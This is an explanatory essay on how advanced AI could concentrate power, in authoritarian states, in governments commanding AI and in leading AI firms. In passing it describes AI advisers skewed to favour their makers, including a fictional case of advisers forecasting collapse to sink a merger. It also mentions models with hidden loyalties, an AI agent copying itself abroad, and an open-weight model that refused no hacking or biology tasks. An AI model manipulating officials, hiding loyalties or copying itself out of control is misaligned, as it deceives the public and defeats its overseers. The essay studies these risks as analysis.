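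Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that AI could make this worse. Officials in authoritarian states distort data that affect their careers, and a system that learns from those data will repeat the distortions. Democracies also have biased algorithms, but critics there can point out the mistakes. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, described the 2022 essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and praised the political scientist Eddie Yang for testing a similar idea.

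In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese company used to identify politically sensitive content. Decades of censorship had taught people not to post what they thought, so AI trained on their posts was bad at recognising dissent. Adding more such posts hardly helped. Yang argues that more repression leaves the AI less information to learn from.

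Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Twitter posts by Chinese speakers, which the government could not censor. Law thinks this is only a partial solution, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. The improvement also means that repressive governments benefit from free speech in other countries, a dependence Yang also discusses in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. A regime that ruled the whole world would lose this benefit, because there would be no free countries to supply the data.

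Yang's experiment concerned censorship software, and a government with much more capable AI might escape some of these problems. An AI official has no career to protect and could be both loyal and competent, so the ruler would not have to choose between the two. But a ruler who had his AI retrained whenever it brought bad news would soon have an AI that flattered him. A ruler with a robot army could survive being completely wrong about public opinion, but his ignorance could still lead him to start a disastrous war.

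Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states control people by threatening punishment and appealing to loyalty to a party or nation. Neither works on an AI agent, which nobody can put in prison and which might copy itself abroad. Veitch, who teaches law at the University of Hong Kong, also expects automation to leave such states with many unemployed and disaffected citizens.

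However, a regime only needs its AI to behave loyally, whether or not it feels any loyalty, so the first part of Veitch's argument depends on whether alignment works. The unemployed could be a serious threat if AI took their jobs before it could replace the police, but their anger would matter much less once it could do both.

### Whom should AI obey?

Forethought's report on coups proposes several rules for government AI. These systems should follow the law and not serve a political party. No single person should control enough military AI to take over the state, so orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one. Armies should also develop their systems with AI from several independent companies, in case one company's AI is compromised.

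An AI system told to follow the law may not know enough to judge what is legal, and a court and a president may disagree about it. In 2025 the military left legal judgements to human operators and designed its AI to follow instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists the orders are legal, but they admit that people may be reluctant to trust AI with that decision.

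In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. It wants Claude to refuse such requests, as a soldier or official might have done. Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model might follow different rules.

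A dispute with the US military soon tested how much a company could refuse. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. It also pointed out that the government could already legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could now assemble into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Requiring AI use to be lawful would not have prevented this kind of surveillance.

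The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and said it included similar limits.

One objection to all these rules is that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous could remove them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that this might happen, but reply that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think many leaders would seize extra power only if they had an easy chance, so even removable rules could prevent some attempts. The events of 2026 partly support this reply. Anthropic kept its terms, but the government could punish the company and turn to a competitor. Having several suppliers protects a country against one compromised company, but also makes it easier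 for a government to replace a company that refuses.

AI that can refuse a government's orders also gives power to the company that trained it, which voters did not choose. Anthropic's constitution limits this somewhat, because Claude may openly decline a task but is not supposed to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Whoever controls the retraining can therefore remove Claude's objections. If the company alone controls it, its executives have a veto over the government, but a president who controlled it could remove the protection when he wanted to give orders that Claude would refuse.

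Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies publish their model specifications, let outsiders audit their models for hidden loyalties and share decisions about AI development more widely. They note that laws are harder to establish than company policies but also harder to remove. A legislature could bar the president and the supplier from changing the rules for military AI without its consent, but it would need inspectors with enough access and expertise to detect violations.

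## Can a leading AI firm make its lead permanent?

A company has no army, and a government can tax it, break it up or take it over. A frontier firm, one that builds the most capable AI models, could still try to entrench its market position, its executives' control of the firm, or its influence over government. It could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, for example, so the other shareholders could not vote him out even if Meta's AI fell far behind. Officials could also keep relying on a firm's advice while it lost customers to a rival.

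### How a lead could grow

Training a frontier model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that xAI's 2025 model Grok-4 cost $480 million to train. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which a firm with more computing power builds better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Information also costs almost nothing to copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition therefore pushes its price towards zero, so anyone who pays to produce it needs some market power to earn the money back. But cheap copying also helps imitators, who can skip much of the research.

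AI differs from other industries with high fixed costs and few firms, such as aircraft manufacturing, because AI systems may be able to design their successors. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile in 2025, thinks the first firm to automate AI research might pull away rapidly from its rivals, as each generation of AI built a better one. But rivals could start the same process a few months later, and the leader would then stay in front only if it had started far enough ahead or gained an enormous amount at the beginning. The leader could also use its newest models internally before selling them, so its lead might be larger than it appears from its public products.

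A firm with a temporary lead could try to make it last. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, suggests it might buy up most of the world's AI chips, because investors preferred it or because its better algorithms earned more from each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules, fight antitrust cases and make the government depend on its services. Even a sensible rule can burden rivals. A $10 million safety test would be trivial for the largest AI companies but could shut out a start-up.

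AI could do some of the lobbying. 80,000 Hours imagines a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, offering money and AI help with re-election. The AI systems that officials and voters ask for advice might also favour the companies that built them, either by design or because training skewed them and nobody checked how. In the profile's fictional example, a president proposes to block an AI company's merger. AI advisers that run on the company's own technology forecast economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Hadshar considers this kind of influence the least studied part of the problem, and acknowledges that people may prove hard to manipulate.

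She also gives reasons why no firm might get far ahead of its rivals. The feedback from automated research could die out. Progress might come to depend less on huge training runs and more on the computing power a model uses to answer a question, which more companies could afford. Executives who doubted their AI's alignment might be afraid to use it to gain power.

### When employees can no longer walk out

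In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company would have been worth very little without its researchers.

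The employees used their power on behalf of an executive, so the episode does not show that staff reliably restrain the person in charge. But employees can also walk out because they object to a chief executive. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier and built a competitor, which is a more lasting check than a letter threatening to quit.

An AI workforce could do neither. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described firms that replace their employees with AI systems intensely loyal to a few people at the top. If AI had done OpenAI's research in 2023, whoever controlled the AI, whether the board or Altman, could have ignored the letter. If Altman had controlled it, he could have ignored the board as well.

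### Outgrowing the world

A country or company "outgrows the world" if it grows faster than everyone else for so long that it produces nearly everything, without conquering anyone. Even the largest companies are now small relative to the world economy. Walmart had the highest revenue of any company in 2025, equal to about 0.6% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours.

Suppose an actor produces 1% of world output, so everyone else together produces 99 times as much. To reach 99%, it must produce 99 times as much as everyone else, so the ratio of its output to theirs must grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. If the actor doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 10%, the ratio grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, each year. At that rate, the actor reaches 99% in about 15 years.

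| Actor's yearly growth | Yearly growth of everyone else | Years from 1% to half of world output | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 8 | 15 |
| 50% | 10% | 15 | 30 |
| 30% | 3% | 20 | 40 |
| 100% | 100% | never | never |

An economy that doubled every year would be far outside historical experience, but some economists think full automation could bring much faster growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research alone might not be enough. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* estimates that an economy with free labour would double roughly every year. Davidson notes that most economists expect no such acceleration.

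Keeping the growth gap open for 15 or 40 years would be difficult. It would require that nobody else copy the technology. If the rest of the world caught up after one year of the fastest scenario, the firm's share of world output would have risen from 1% to 1.8% and would stay there. Governments would also have to refrain from breaking the firm up or taxing away its advantage. A tax that took half of each year's growth would only double the time needed, as the table's second row shows, but a higher one could close the gap completely. Finally, the firm could not depend on outside suppliers, because a supplier of chips, minerals or electricity could refuse to sell, or raise its prices until it captured most of the gains.

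Davidson considers imitation the strongest objection. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Customers can train models on the answers they buy, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so German workers would probably build robots in German factories with instructions from American AI, leaving Germany with the robots. If everyone had the technology, an actor would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, since the others could otherwise trade among themselves and grow faster.

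A company might find it easier than a country to refuse sales from which its rivals would learn too much. But to outgrow the world it would need physical capital as well as software, and the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. In Davidson's example, a firm acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. To exceed the world's total in that time, the machinery would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. With annual doubling, the firm would need almost nine years of monopoly, even if nobody else's capital grew. Davidson later decided that very fast doubling was more plausible than he had first thought, because the firm might by then have AI well beyond human level. Overall, he thought a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

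### The leaders' position in late 2026

So far, imitation has been quick. One measure is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap shows no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026.

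Other measures give somewhat different lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's cybersecurity figure in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

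These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models for. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which outsiders lack.

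A lag of three months matters more when growth is faster. If a leader and a follower both double their output every year, a leader three months ahead is always about 19% larger. If both double every month, the leader is always eight times as large. The present lag is therefore reassuring only while AI progress is too slow for a few months to be decisive.

The leading firms also keep overtaking each other. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's general index, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). The race was even tighter on a different index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored above the best models from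 Google and OpenAI and below only Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Revenue has been just as unstable. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%, and that Anthropic's then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. OpenAI's early lead in customers did not stop Anthropic, a smaller competitor, from growing much faster.

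### Is AI already speeding up its makers?

This could change if automated research began to favour the leading firm. The evidence so far is mixed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls well short of AI that does the research alone.

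AI did less well on a direct test of inventiveness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and AI may greatly speed up research without inventing anything of this kind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

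Faster research entrenches a leader only if the leader benefits more than its rivals. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all speed up by about the same amount, none will pull away from the others, though all three may leave behind companies that cannot afford the chips.

### Competition within a small group

A few firms could compete for the lead for decades while no other firm had a chance of catching up. Marciniak notes that competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers with many products to choose from may still have little choice about who controls the infrastructure. Computing power is also concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

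Newcomers can still succeed, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google to do so. Amazon also makes the best American open-weight model. Firms that compete for customers may still share an interest in low taxes on AI profits, or in rules that a start-up could not afford to follow. Hadshar thinks AI might enrich a whole sector instead of one company, and that this could be enough to strip elections of most of their influence.

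Competition among AI firms weakens each firm's hold over the government, as Anthropic's dispute with the US military showed, but it does not give the public more say over the firms or officials.

### Who should control the most capable AI?

A government could restrain AI executives by supervising their companies closely or taking control of the technology. 80,000 Hours warns that this would also make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. If a president controlled the only frontier developer, no independent supplier could refuse to provide him with frontier AI.

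Sharing AI widely avoids giving either side a monopoly, but it gives dangerous abilities to unsupervised people. A developer cannot enforce safeguards after publishing a model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that evaluators gave it. Bogaart and colleagues report that its successor, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in Epoch's controlled test. Keeping one company's model secret may not help much either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that restricting Anthropic's Mythos was pointless when freely available models were catching up.

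Publishing weights also spreads power less than it seems. Vincent and colleagues note that people need capital to run or profit from an open model, and that the best closed models may stay ahead. They would rather have journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies over the use of their work. This would create new centres of power outside both the companies and the state, though AI companies might need these producers less as AI did more of their work.

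80,000 Hours proposes a compromise in which capabilities are shared widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. A legislature with its own access to frontier AI could check a company's or a president's claims. Somebody would still have to decide which bodies to trust. Tighter security around the models would make it harder for insiders to tamper with them, but it would also slow their spread.

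Existing law only partly addresses the risk of a permanent lead. US antitrust law generally targets firms that gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, so a company that pulled ahead because its AI did better research would not have broken the law. Courts are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not order remedies until September 2025. He barred exclusive distribution deals, including for Google's Gemini AI app, but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

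Transparency rules are newer. The European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to summarise for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects certain employees who report such risks. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or very costly damage from weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. So an engineer who discovered that executives were secretly training a model to favour their own interests might not qualify for protection.
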